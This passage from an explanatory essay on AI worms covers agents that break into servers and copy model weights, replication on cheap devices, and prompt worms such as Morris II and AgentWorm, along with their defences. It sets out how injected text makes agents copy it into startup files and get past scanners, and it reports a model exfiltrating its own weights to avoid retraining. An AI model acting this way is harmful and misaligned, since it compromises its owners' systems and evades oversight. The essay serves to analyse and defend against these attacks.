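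OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs.

The researchers had the Claude and GPT models copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than their own, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private. The 81% is therefore how often Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a server and installed Qwen there. Any further spread would have depended on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time.

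For most conventional worms, getting into a machine is hard and copying is easy. The reverse was true for Claude Opus 4, which took over the server in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. This is partly because the servers were easy to break into. Each had a single simple flaw, and the web application held a username and password for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in practice. But a language model is also much harder to copy than a worm like Slammer, which fitted into one packet.

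Excluding refusals raises the success rates of some models considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124, so their success rates over all runs were only 15% and 7%. The rates that exclude refusals are still the better guide to what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India through three different flaws. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. An unbroken chain like this is probably not typical, because if each step had the 33% success rate in the table, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. Qwen3.5-122B, tested separately on the second and third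 steps, had success rates of 9% and 6%.

A low success rate would not necessarily stop a worm, because it can keep trying. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce another. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take about as long, each copy would make a new one every 8 to 17 hours. The worm would also need a supply of suitable servers, and its failed attempts would have to go unnoticed.

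### How well models break into ordinary servers

Air and colleagues' table covers only one flaw. Luo, Dai and colleagues ran a broader test in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (2026), a study led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. They collected 30 flaws published between 2015 and 2025, all of which let an outsider run programs on the machine. They then built 300 servers, each running one program with one of these flaws alongside either one or three secure programs. The agent received only the server's address and some general security tools. It had three tries at each server, of up to about 40 minutes each, and succeeded if any of them worked.

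The 19 models tested each broke into between 10.7% and 69.3% of the servers. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and the weakest were models from 2024. Adding secure programs made little difference. The average success rate across all models fell from 39% with one secure program to 36% with three.

Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a test of general ability, also broke into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 for the simpler servers and 0.83 for the others. This bears on whether weak programs can do only limited harm. The number of machines Code Red could infect depended on how many had the flaw it exploited, whereas the number an AI worm can infect also depends on how good its model is at finding a way in.

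But some of the models' success came from their tools, which included a public library of ready-made exploits. Gemini 3 Pro could use a flaw that became public after its training data ended because the library contained an exploit for it. An ordinary program could also work through such a library, though it would struggle when an exploit needed adjusting. Guan and colleagues found that their worm did about as well without ready-made exploits as with them, which suggests that a model can do more than choose well from a list.

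Luo and colleagues point out that breaking into one server is only the start of a serious attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) goes further by testing AI models on simulations of whole company networks. It deliberately left a way in for the model to find in its earlier simulations, but not in Zero Energy, a better-protected network that took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run.

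GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models built their own tools and tested their own theories about possible weaknesses in the network, something AISI had not seen in its simulations before.

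AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, which gave the models more access at the start than it intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting into one machine. The result is therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. This limitation matters less for a worm, which needs to get into a company's network only once and can then spread from the inside.

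A worm cannot carry a copy of either model, because OpenAI has not released the weights. Open-weight models may catch up fairly soon. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best ones trailed private models by four to seven months. If that gap held, a downloadable model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

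### Soft targets and no defenders

The main criticism of the two worm experiments is that the targets were too easy. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, describes Guan and colleagues' network as a "target-rich test environment". He doubts the worm would work reliably even in a minimally defended company, because ordinary monitoring could detect its scanning and repeated attempts to break in.

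Guan and colleagues concede that every machine on their network had a weakness, that none had security software that could block an attack, and that every machine could connect to every other. They call the last of these a worst case and think dividing the network into sections would have greatly limited the worm's spread. They also chose not to give the worm any way to hide, and it left regular traces, such as using the same stolen password on one machine after another.

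The lack of secure machines in the test network probably matters most, because an AI worm spends so much effort on each target. Slammer tried about 57,000 addresses for every vulnerable machine it found, but at 4,000 addresses a second this took only about 14 seconds. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each machine. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine, it would spread about ten times more slowly. It reached half of the test network in about five days, so it would then need about seven weeks to reach half of the vulnerable machines. A better model might recognise secure machines sooner. Luo and colleagues found that secure programs on the same server hardly distracted the models, which is mildly encouraging for an attacker, but they did not test servers with no flaw at all.

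One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* calls the program in Palisade's experiment "a worm with a planner attached". Critics of the experiment also say that moving the model around a company's network could attract attention, because a copy of Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that companies which run AI models routinely move files of this size, so the transfer might not stand out there. These are also the companies with suitable processors. But that reasoning would not apply to a hospital or an accounting firm.

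The criticism about easy targets is much weaker against AISI's result, because AISI designed Zero Energy to be hard to break into. But Zero Energy had only automatic defences, with no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. There is some evidence that these models find avoiding detection harder than breaking in. In tests by the security company Irregular, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of the tasks that required it to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on those tasks, although the newer model was much better at attacking complete networks. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

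None of these experiments combines the conditions that a dangerous AI worm would face. The worms that carried or shared an open-weight model attacked easy targets, and the models that beat a well-protected network were private and did not copy themselves.

### Why one patch would not stop it

One patch kept WannaCry out of a machine, but an adaptive worm can look for another way in. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and ten different flaws, each on 100 machines picked at random. A worm with an exploit for one flaw can infect 100 machines, and patching that flaw stops it. A worm that can use all ten flaws can infect about 650 machines. Patching one flaw everywhere only reduces that to about 610, and patching five still leaves about 410.

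A conventional worm with ten exploits could infect the same 650 machines, so in this respect an AI worm differs only in degree. But the conventional worm's creators would have to obtain or write all ten exploits before releasing it. Defenders who captured a copy could also find the full list of flaws it used and tell everyone what to patch, as the MIT and Berkeley teams did with the Morris worm. A captured AI worm would not contain a complete list, because the model works out many of its attacks only when it reaches a machine. The worm could also start using flaws that became public after its release.

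Live Science quotes Tom Vazdar, who teaches cybersecurity and AI at the Open Institute of Technology, as saying, "Patch one hole, and it finds another." This is true only if there is another hole, and the experiment did not test the claim, because nobody patched any machines while the worm was running.

The mix of operating systems that Geer and colleagues recommended would also give less protection. Guan and colleagues' worm spread between Linux and Windows machines in the same run. Some protection remained, since the worm gained administrator rights on Windows in less than half of its attempts, compared with 72% for similar attacks that mostly involved Linux. Guan and colleagues think this is because the model's training data included less about controlling Windows through typed commands. A company with unusual systems might also benefit, but the advantage would shrink as models improved.

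An adaptive worm may also escape limits that its author put in or left in by mistake. Several times, the worm in Toronto rewrote its own code after an attack or a copying attempt failed, although the researchers had not told it to improve itself. They had expected controls inside the infected machines to be unreliable, so they put every barrier outside them. They also checked the machines directly instead of trusting the worm's own records. A worm that can repair itself is less likely to be held back by a bug like the one in SirCam. The same ability would make an emergency stop like the one at Xerox PARC less dependable.

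### What the worm still needs

An adaptive worm still needs a weakness to exploit. The Toronto worm relied on known flaws, weak passwords and poor settings, not zero-days. The usual precautions of prompt patching, strong passwords and a second login step would have removed many of its ways in. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science that it was "technically correct and emotionally misleading" to say such a worm could target almost any device. Any connected device with vulnerable software has always been at risk from worms.

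The practical difference is that companies would have to do all of these things on nearly every machine. Before 2026 an organisation could neglect an obscure device fairly safely, because few attackers would spend time working out how to break into it. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm removes this protection, because it runs on stolen computers and each extra attack costs its author nothing. A camera with a default password is then worth attacking even if it holds no useful data, because the worm can use it to reach other machines.

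The adaptive worm's greatest weakness is that it spreads slowly. It grew from one machine to half of the test network in five days, which is about four doublings, or one every 30 hours. Code Red doubled about every 23 minutes. By the growth equation, a worm that doubles every 30 hours stops growing if people clean each infected machine and fix its vulnerability within about 43 hours on average. For Code Red, the limit was 33 minutes.

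Two days is a realistic deadline for a security team that knows it is under attack, but many companies would not know. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant's finding that organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Human intruders usually try to hide, so companies would probably notice a worm as noisy as the Toronto one much sooner, but a later version might hide too.

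The doubling time averaged 30 hours, but the first few doublings were faster, so defenders would have had less than 43 hours at that stage. The worm at first added about one machine every seven or eight hours, a roughly steady rate, whereas Code Red's spread had accelerated. One likely reason is that all the copies shared the same pool of processors. Each new copy could look for more targets, but it added no computing power to work out how to attack them.

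## Why a language model is a heavy thing to copy

Outside a laboratory, an AI worm would have no ready-made pool of processors to share. It would have to find machines that could run its model and then copy the model onto them. Slammer's whole program was 376 bytes. The largest set of weights that Air and colleagues had their agents copy was about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as large.

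### How long a transfer takes

A model's size depends on how many parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) it has and how much space each one takes up. The 119-gigabyte model has 122 billion parameters at about one byte each. Rounding the parameters to half a byte each shrinks a model further but lowers its quality somewhat. A model with nine or ten billion parameters (written 9B or 10B) then takes up about 5 gigabytes.

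Network speeds are measured in bits per second. At eight bits to a byte, 119 gigabytes is 952 gigabits, which takes 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes, to send at 1 gigabit per second. The table also includes a model with 5 trillion parameters, at one byte each, because *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the largest private models may be that big.

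| What the worm sends | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer's packet (404 bytes) | 0.03 milliseconds | 0.003 milliseconds |
| 5-gigabyte model | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 119-gigabyte model | 2 hours 39 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 5,000-gigabyte model | 4.6 days | 11 hours |

These are minimum times. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download, and at an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, even the 5-gigabyte model would take 33 minutes to send.

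Transfer time alone would not make an AI worm slow. If each infected machine sent one copy at a time over a 100-megabit link, a worm carrying the 119-gigabyte model could double no faster than once every 2 hours and 39 minutes. That is about seven times Code Red's doubling time, but the worm could still reach two million machines in under three days. With the 5-gigabyte model, the shortest doubling time would be about seven minutes.

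Transfers can fail, though. In Air and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 found the model's files in 35 runs but moved them to the new server in only eight. Claude Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 runs, but just six of the copies answered requests. Claude Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 runs and got 29 working copies. For the open-weight models, Air and colleagues mostly blame transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for text, rather than a lack of ability. The Claude results suggest that ability matters too, since the later models got much further with the same files.

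### Memory and speed

A computer normally has to hold the whole model in memory. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the computer must read through all the weights the model uses. This sets a simple speed limit:

tokens per second ≤ gigabytes read from memory per second / gigabytes of weights used per token

Suppose an ordinary PC can read 50 gigabytes per second. Running a 5-gigabyte model, the PC can produce at most ten tokens per second. An A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so its limit is 400 tokens per second. If an agent needs to write 100,000 tokens (an invented figure) to work out how to break into a machine, at these speeds the PC takes nearly three hours and the A100 about four minutes.

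Some models use only part of their weights for each token. This makes them faster, but the computer still needs enough memory to hold all the weights. The 122B model, for example, uses about 10 billion at a time. Air and colleagues ran it on two H100 processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Their 27B and 35B models ran on a single A100, an older processor, at $1 to $2 an hour, and should also fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

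Few servers open to the internet have such processors. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to an AI worm is probably finding servers with these processors that an agent can both reach and break into. Their experiment didn't test this because they gave each agent its target's address.

For the biggest models, the hardware is a much greater obstacle. A model with 5 trillion one-byte parameters would fill the memory of more than 60 H100s. One expert told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable, could not feasibly copy itself currently because it needs so many resources.

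### Ways to avoid carrying the whole model

The simplest way to make a model easier to copy is to use a smaller one, but very small models make basic mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 1B-parameter model (a 768-megabyte file) on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is one person's informal test, but a model that can't keep to a list of three devices is unlikely to be able to break into another computer.

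A worm can also use one strong machine to do the reasoning for many weak ones, as the worm that Guan and colleagues tested did. This lets it infect a camera or a printer that could never run a language model. The copies on weak machines stop planning attacks if they lose contact with every machine that has the model.

The new machine can also download the model from a public site. In a minority of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent got the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had suggested it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. The attacking machine then sends almost nothing, but the new machine still has to receive and store the whole model.

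An agent can also split a model across several weak machines, each of which holds part of it and passes its results to the next, or it can rent processors. Researchers at Anthropic tried splitting a model in 2026. Simpler tests over the previous several years had checked only whether models could copy themselves.

### Earlier tests of self-replication

In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave early agents 12 tasks of the kind a self-replicating system would need to do. The agents completed only the easiest.

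Researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, copied themselves in 50% and 90% of attempts, respectively. The online post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* notes some statistical gaps in the work. In March 2025 the Fudan group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could replicate. But these agents already had access to the place where they put the copy, so they did not have to break in. The tests showed that a model could install software, which was a real advance on 2023 but much less than a worm has to do.

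RepliBench covers more of the process. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test whether a model can get money and computing power, copy weights out of a company, install them elsewhere and keep them running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built it at AISI, tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication yet, though the models could do many of the steps and were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups.

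RepliBench scored each task separately, which can make a model look closer to replicating than it is. Air and colleagues divided replication into eight steps. If the steps are independent, an agent that succeeds at each one 70% of the time completes all eight in only about 6% of attempts. At 90% per step, it completes all eight in about 43% of attempts, so a fairly modest improvement at each step can make replication much more likely.

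As models got better at replicating autonomously, AI companies gave this ability less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once listed it as an ability that would require stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require them, and in 2026 removed it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release.

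### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examines whether an AI worm could run on everyday devices with built-in computers, such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. It concludes that small models may be months away from doing this.

*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an experiment that first tested whether a small model could set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. It is hard to write an ordinary program that does this, because each device needs different software and fails in its own way. A 9B model managed to set up another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from a small circuit board to a Mac and a PC with a powerful graphics card.

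The 9B model also did better when earlier copies left it notes about what had gone wrong. Its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Access to help from a much stronger model made no difference, because the 9B model could not come up with useful questions. If notes helped in the same way in a real outbreak, a worm could get better at installing itself as it spread, without any change to its weights.

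Next they tested the whole process on eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. They started a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself across and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in sequence.

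GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, and the model it installed was again Llama 3.1 8B, not a copy of itself. Every device also had an open port that required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman disclosed both points and called the result an upper limit on real-world success.

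Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had "engineered" it to succeed. He is right about the hacking and largely right about self-replication, since disconnecting one server would have stopped the spread. His complaint that the researchers told the programs to spread is weaker. Every worm spread because someone wrote it to, and a criminal could give a model the same instruction.

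In a third experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for a 26B model, so they divided the model among all 15. It ran at only 0.39 tokens per second, a speed at which the 100,000 tokens in the earlier example would take three days. This fits their estimate that such a worm would take days to double in number. Once it had found a way to attack one type of box, however, it could reuse the method on identical ones with little further computation.

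### Whether the projection has come true

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their past rate. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), another Chinese article, reports that the researchers took about 30 billion parameters as the largest model size that a group of such devices could run, and GLM-5.2 as the least capable model that could complete the process. Small models have gained 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index of general ability.

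As of early December 2026, it is too soon to say whether the projection was right. The clearest confirmation would be a model with 30B parameters or fewer completing the eight-machine test. Luo and colleagues found that general ability closely tracked success at breaking into servers, so an index of general ability is a reasonable guide to when that might happen, but it could easily be wrong by several months.

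Months before Zhou and Freeman published, the 27B model in Air and colleagues' tests had replicated end to end, but on servers with data-centre processors, where a model is much easier to set up than on a TV box. No one has yet shown that a small model running on cheap devices can replicate end to end among them, which is a narrower gap than the headlines suggested. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

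### How many cheap devices a worm could take

In 2016, a simple program called Mirai took over such devices by trying about 60 common username and password pairs. It worked on internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers because their owners had rarely changed the factory passwords. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. In October 2016, attackers used infected devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix for much of the day. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but it often returned within minutes because the password was still the same.

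Most of these devices had far too little memory to run a useful language model. TV boxes are more suitable. A later botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. If all of them matched the boxes in Anthropic's experiment, they would form about 133,000 groups of 15, with each group running one copy of the 26B model. Each group would produce 0.39 tokens per second, or about 52,000 across all of them. 量子位 gives a total of 80,000, which it says matches the output of 40 H100s.

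Even the higher total, 40 H100s, would cost only $100 to $160 an hour to rent at the prices Air and colleagues give. A criminal who only wanted computing power would find renting much easier than infecting two million TV boxes. The advantage of the boxes is that no company can switch them all off.

### An agent that pays its own rent

An agent that could earn money would not need to break into computers to copy itself. METR described this possibility in 2024 and called it "rogue replication". In its scenario, AI agents outside human control make money, for example through online fraud, and spend it on processors to run more copies, which earn more money.

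At $1 to $2 an hour, one A100 costs $24 to $48 a day. An agent that made $100 a day could keep itself running and pay for at least one more copy. The population would grow as long as each new copy earned more than its rent. This seems the most uncertain part of the argument, because thousands of copies running the same scams would compete for the same victims, both with each other and with human criminals using the same models. Banks and police would also respond as losses grew.

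A company that rents out processors can also close an agent's account. METR argues that agents could rent through shell companies or buy hardware from small sellers, so that nobody would know which customers to cut off. That may work for a few copies among many legitimate customers. But each additional account or delivery makes discovery more likely, and an agent would usually need human helpers to house the hardware it bought.

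Air and colleagues also point out that the most capable models are private, so a rogue one would first have to get its own weights out of the company that made it, or build a substitute. Open-weight models avoid this problem, but they are generally less capable.

It is also unclear whether an AI agent would try to replicate without an instruction. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the success rate it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and in 0.5% without that training. A person who deliberately releases an AI worm could instruct it to replicate, so this doubt applies only to agents that escape by themselves.

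### A month of growth

A worm's doubling time greatly affects how many devices it infects in a month. The table is for a hypothetical worm that starts on one device, with two million devices vulnerable and nobody removing it.

| Doubling time | Infected after 30 days | Time to infect half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Nearly all 2 million | 2.6 days |
| 12 hours | Nearly all 2 million | 10 days |
| 1 day | Nearly all 2 million | 3 weeks |
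| 2 days | About 32,000 | 6 weeks |
| 3 days | About 1,000 | 9 weeks |
| 5 days | 64 | 15 weeks |

A worm that doubles every three days gives defenders weeks to study it, warn manufacturers and block its way in, which is longer than anyone had with Slammer or WannaCry. But a thousand infected TV boxes scattered around the world might go unnoticed, and then most of the extra time would pass before anyone began to respond.

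A slow-growing worm also doesn't stop spreading by itself. By the growth equation, a worm that doubles every three days shrinks only if people remove it from each device within about four days on average and fix the vulnerability that let it in. Owners of computers infected with Conficker took about 18 months to halve the number of infections, and a TV box has no antivirus program to alert its owner to an infection.

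### Whether defenders could shut it off

Defenders contained WannaCry and Conficker by taking control of web addresses that the worms contacted. An AI worm that carries its own model can plan without outside instructions, so it may have no such address. Guan and colleagues argue that their worm has no single point of failure, because every captured machine with a suitable processor can run the model for the others.

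A worm that runs its model on only a few of the infected machines is much easier to deal with than one that runs it on all of them. If one infected machine in 50 runs the model, cleaning that 2% would leave the rest unable to plan attacks until they found another machine that could run it. The owners of those machines would also be the most likely to look after them. A company that pays thousands of dollars a month for processors will probably notice if they are busy with someone else's work.

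The weights could help defenders. Even if an AI worm varied its attacks, its copies would usually carry the same very large file, which security software could recognise. The worm could disguise the file, but the model has to be readable in memory while it runs. Public download sites could also refuse requests from infected machines, but this would be difficult for a popular model with many legitimate users, and it wouldn't stop copies that pass the weights directly to one another.

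Internet providers might spot the transfers, because a TV box that repeatedly sent several gigabytes to strangers would stand out. Downloading a model would look normal, since a box receives that much whenever someone watches a few films.

A model split across many homes would also be fragile, because switching off any one of its boxes would stop it. If 15 boxes share a model and each is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on together only 46% of the time. 量子位 suggests that unplugging one box would make no difference, which may be true of a network of two million boxes but not of the 15 that share a model. The worm would need spare boxes with duplicate parts of the model, so the same number of devices would support fewer copies.

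These weaknesses would make a worm on household devices slow and unreliable, but they would not remove it. Making the devices more secure before an outbreak is more promising. Britain has already banned weak default passwords on new devices, which would have stopped most of Mirai's spread but does nothing for devices people already own. Internet providers could protect those by blocking the port a worm uses, without the owners having to do anything, although an adaptive worm could look for another open port.

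## Self-copying instructions that spread between AI applications

An AI worm that carries its own model has to find a machine that can run that model. A prompt worm avoids this problem by copying only a short text between AI applications that already have a model, often one rented from a provider such as OpenAI or Google. The text makes each application that receives it repeat it to others.

### How a text can spread like a program

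A language model receives its owner's instructions, the emails it has to summarise and the web pages it opens as one stream of text. It cannot reliably distinguish orders from information. Someone can therefore hide an order in an email and hope that the model obeys it, which is called prompt injection. If the order is to include the whole text in the next message it sends, the text spreads.

A worm has to find targets, get into them, transfer a copy of itself and start that copy. An AI application's normal work does most of this. The application already has people or other agents to write to, its messages carry the copy, and the receiving model starts the copy by reading it. Getting in is the hard part, because the instructions must be worded so that the model obeys them.

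Like the old worms, prompt worms are small and exploit a flaw that many targets share. A published example is about 120 words long, roughly twice the size of Slammer. Thousands of applications use the same few models, a software monoculture like that of Windows, so wording that works on one application may work on many others.

The flaw is also harder to remove than the ones in Windows. Microsoft could fix its file-sharing software without stopping people from sharing files. But people want an assistant to act on some of what it reads, such as an email asking to move a meeting.

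### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, were the first to demonstrate such a worm, which they named Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm. They call it RAGworm in a later version of the paper. They targeted an assistant that drafts emails. Before writing, it searches the user's stored emails for relevant ones and gives them to the model as background, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

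The attacker emails the worm's text to one user, whose assistant stores the email. Later, the user asks the assistant to draft an email, its search of stored emails happens to bring up the attacker's, and the model follows the instructions in it. The draft then contains the worm's text along with private details from the user's other emails. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores the worm's text too.

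The text has three parts: wording that gets the model to set aside its usual rules, an instruction to copy the text, and an instruction to do a specific harm. Cohen and colleagues think only the first part is difficult to write, and people share wording for it online.

Researchers tested one worm on AI assistants they had built, using real emails from employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. About one in five of the emails the model wrote infected a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that after passing through 20 assistants, the worm still copied itself and leaked data nearly every time with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

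Suppose each infected assistant writes ten emails a day (an invented figure) to people who all use the same kind of assistant. It would infect two others a day, and by the growth equation, the number of infected assistants would double about every eight hours. If only one recipient in ten used that kind of assistant, the number would double about every three and a half days.

The worm has obvious weaknesses. A user who read the draft before sending it would probably notice a block of strange instructions and a list of secrets, but nobody makes this check if the application replies automatically. The worm also sends the secrets to the next recipient, who is usually not the attacker.

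Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which compares the text going into the model with the text coming out. A worm has to copy itself into the output, so the two texts are similar. The detector caught every worm in their tests, including some with unfamiliar wording, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. At that rate, a company whose assistants wrote 10,000 harmless emails a day would get about 150 false alarms daily.

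### AgentWorm

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines and connect to chat services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. In April 2026 it had more than 40,000 active copies. Each agent gets its instructions on how to behave from text files, which the software loads every time the agent starts and which the agent can edit.

The worm in *AgentWorm* gets an agent to add the worm's text to its own startup file. From then on, the agent loads and follows that text whenever it restarts, and passes it to other agents in its group chats. Morris II, by contrast, took effect only when a search retrieved it. In all 90 persistence tests, AgentWorm's text was still in the file after five restarts.

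The researchers ran 2,250 trials with unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, meaning that it got into the startup file, carried out its payload after a restart and passed itself on. It could reach an agent through a web page, an add-on called a skill, or plain text in a chat. In a separate test, the researchers measured how many agents in a row it infected, up to five.

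| Route | Success rate | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 agents |
| Skill | 82% | 4.8 agents |
| Text in a chat | 55% | 3.0 agents |

Chains of copying were shortest when the instructions spread through chats, because each model reworded them slightly and made them vaguer. The text of a web page or a skill does not change as more agents read it.

The success rate also varied by model, from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. The monoculture is therefore less uniform than it was with Windows, where an exploit worked on nearly every unpatched machine. But none of the five models was immune, and even with Kimi K2.5, attacks through a skill succeeded about half the time. Repeating the request raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three.

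The flaw also affects Hermes Agent, a separately developed program. Its scanner blocked the original payloads every time. But after the researchers adapted the worm to get past the scanner, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

The study also projects an outbreak among 40,000 agents, assuming that each infected agent contacts five others in every round of messages. With MiniMax M2.5, nearly all of them would have the worm after seven or eight rounds. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents every round, between 37% and 58% would be infected at any time, depending on the model.

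These results depend heavily on the number of contacts per round, which the researchers assumed to be five but did not measure. With one contact per round and the same rate of cleaning, the outbreak would die out. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly, because other messages would distract the agents and people in the chats might notice.

### Defences against AgentWorm

Many agent owners write security rules into the same files that the worm attacks. The strictest rules the researchers found online prohibited the agent from changing its own files in response to a message, web page or skill. Adding these rules cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models in this test. The agent trusted the rules and the worm's text equally, and often followed the worm's text because its steps were more specific.

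Limiting the commands an agent could run stopped the payload completely, but the worm still got into the startup file in 75% of trials and spread in 70%. An infected agent with these limits does no visible harm, so its owner has little reason to check it. If the owner later relaxed the limits, the payload would start to work.

Only a sandbox stopped the worm. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sealed area that it wipes after each session, so the worm's changes never reach the real startup file. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had this setting turned on, but that is a small sample, and only about 50 came from copies of OpenClaw that people had used.

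Convenience may explain part of this. One owner relaxed OpenClaw's separate system for approving commands, reporting that it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

### Worms that cross from one platform to another

*AgentWorm* needed a new version for Hermes Agent. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, built a worm that moved between different agent platforms without changes. They tested three platforms, which they have not named because the makers are still fixing them.

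Many agents check a file of tasks on a schedule. Zha and Wang sent one message that led an agent to write the worm into its task file. At its next scheduled check, the agent read the worm and posted it in a shared chat, where another agent picked it up. The worm infected a chain of three agents on each platform, and another chain of three across platforms, with no human action after the first message. In one test, an agent that could only edit files and send messages passed the worm to one that could run commands, which then ran the attacker's.

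Both models that Zha and Wang tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied with the worm's instructions 100% of the time. But these are small, older models, and Zha and Wang have published few other success rates, so their study is better evidence that such a worm can work than of how often it would.

They also used language models to write worm texts that would survive summarising and rewording. These texts kept more of their meaning than ordinary worm texts, so the vagueness that shortened AgentWorm's chains in chats may not protect agents for long. Texts that survive rewording might also get past a detector like the Virtual Donkey, which looks for similar wording.

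A worm that would die out on a single platform could keep spreading by crossing between platforms. Suppose an infected agent infects, on average, 0.7 others on its own platform and 0.5 on another. Each generation of infections would be smaller than the last if the platforms were isolated, but when they are connected, each infected agent infects an average of 1.2 others and the outbreak grows. *Compositional Threat Analysis* works through a similar case, in which isolating the agents and clearing their stored text reduces the growth factor from 1.09 to 0.38.

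Zha and Wang's defence tracks any text that came from outside. It stops an agent that can still take risky actions from rereading a file that such text has altered. After an agent reads an outside message, it also needs approval to contact other agents or change important files. The defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated, though they tested it on only one platform.

They also prove that no worm can persist and spread under these rules, as long as the software checks every relevant read and action. The rules are inconvenient, though, because an email assistant that needs approval after reading an email can't do much of its job alone.

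### Cases outside the laboratory

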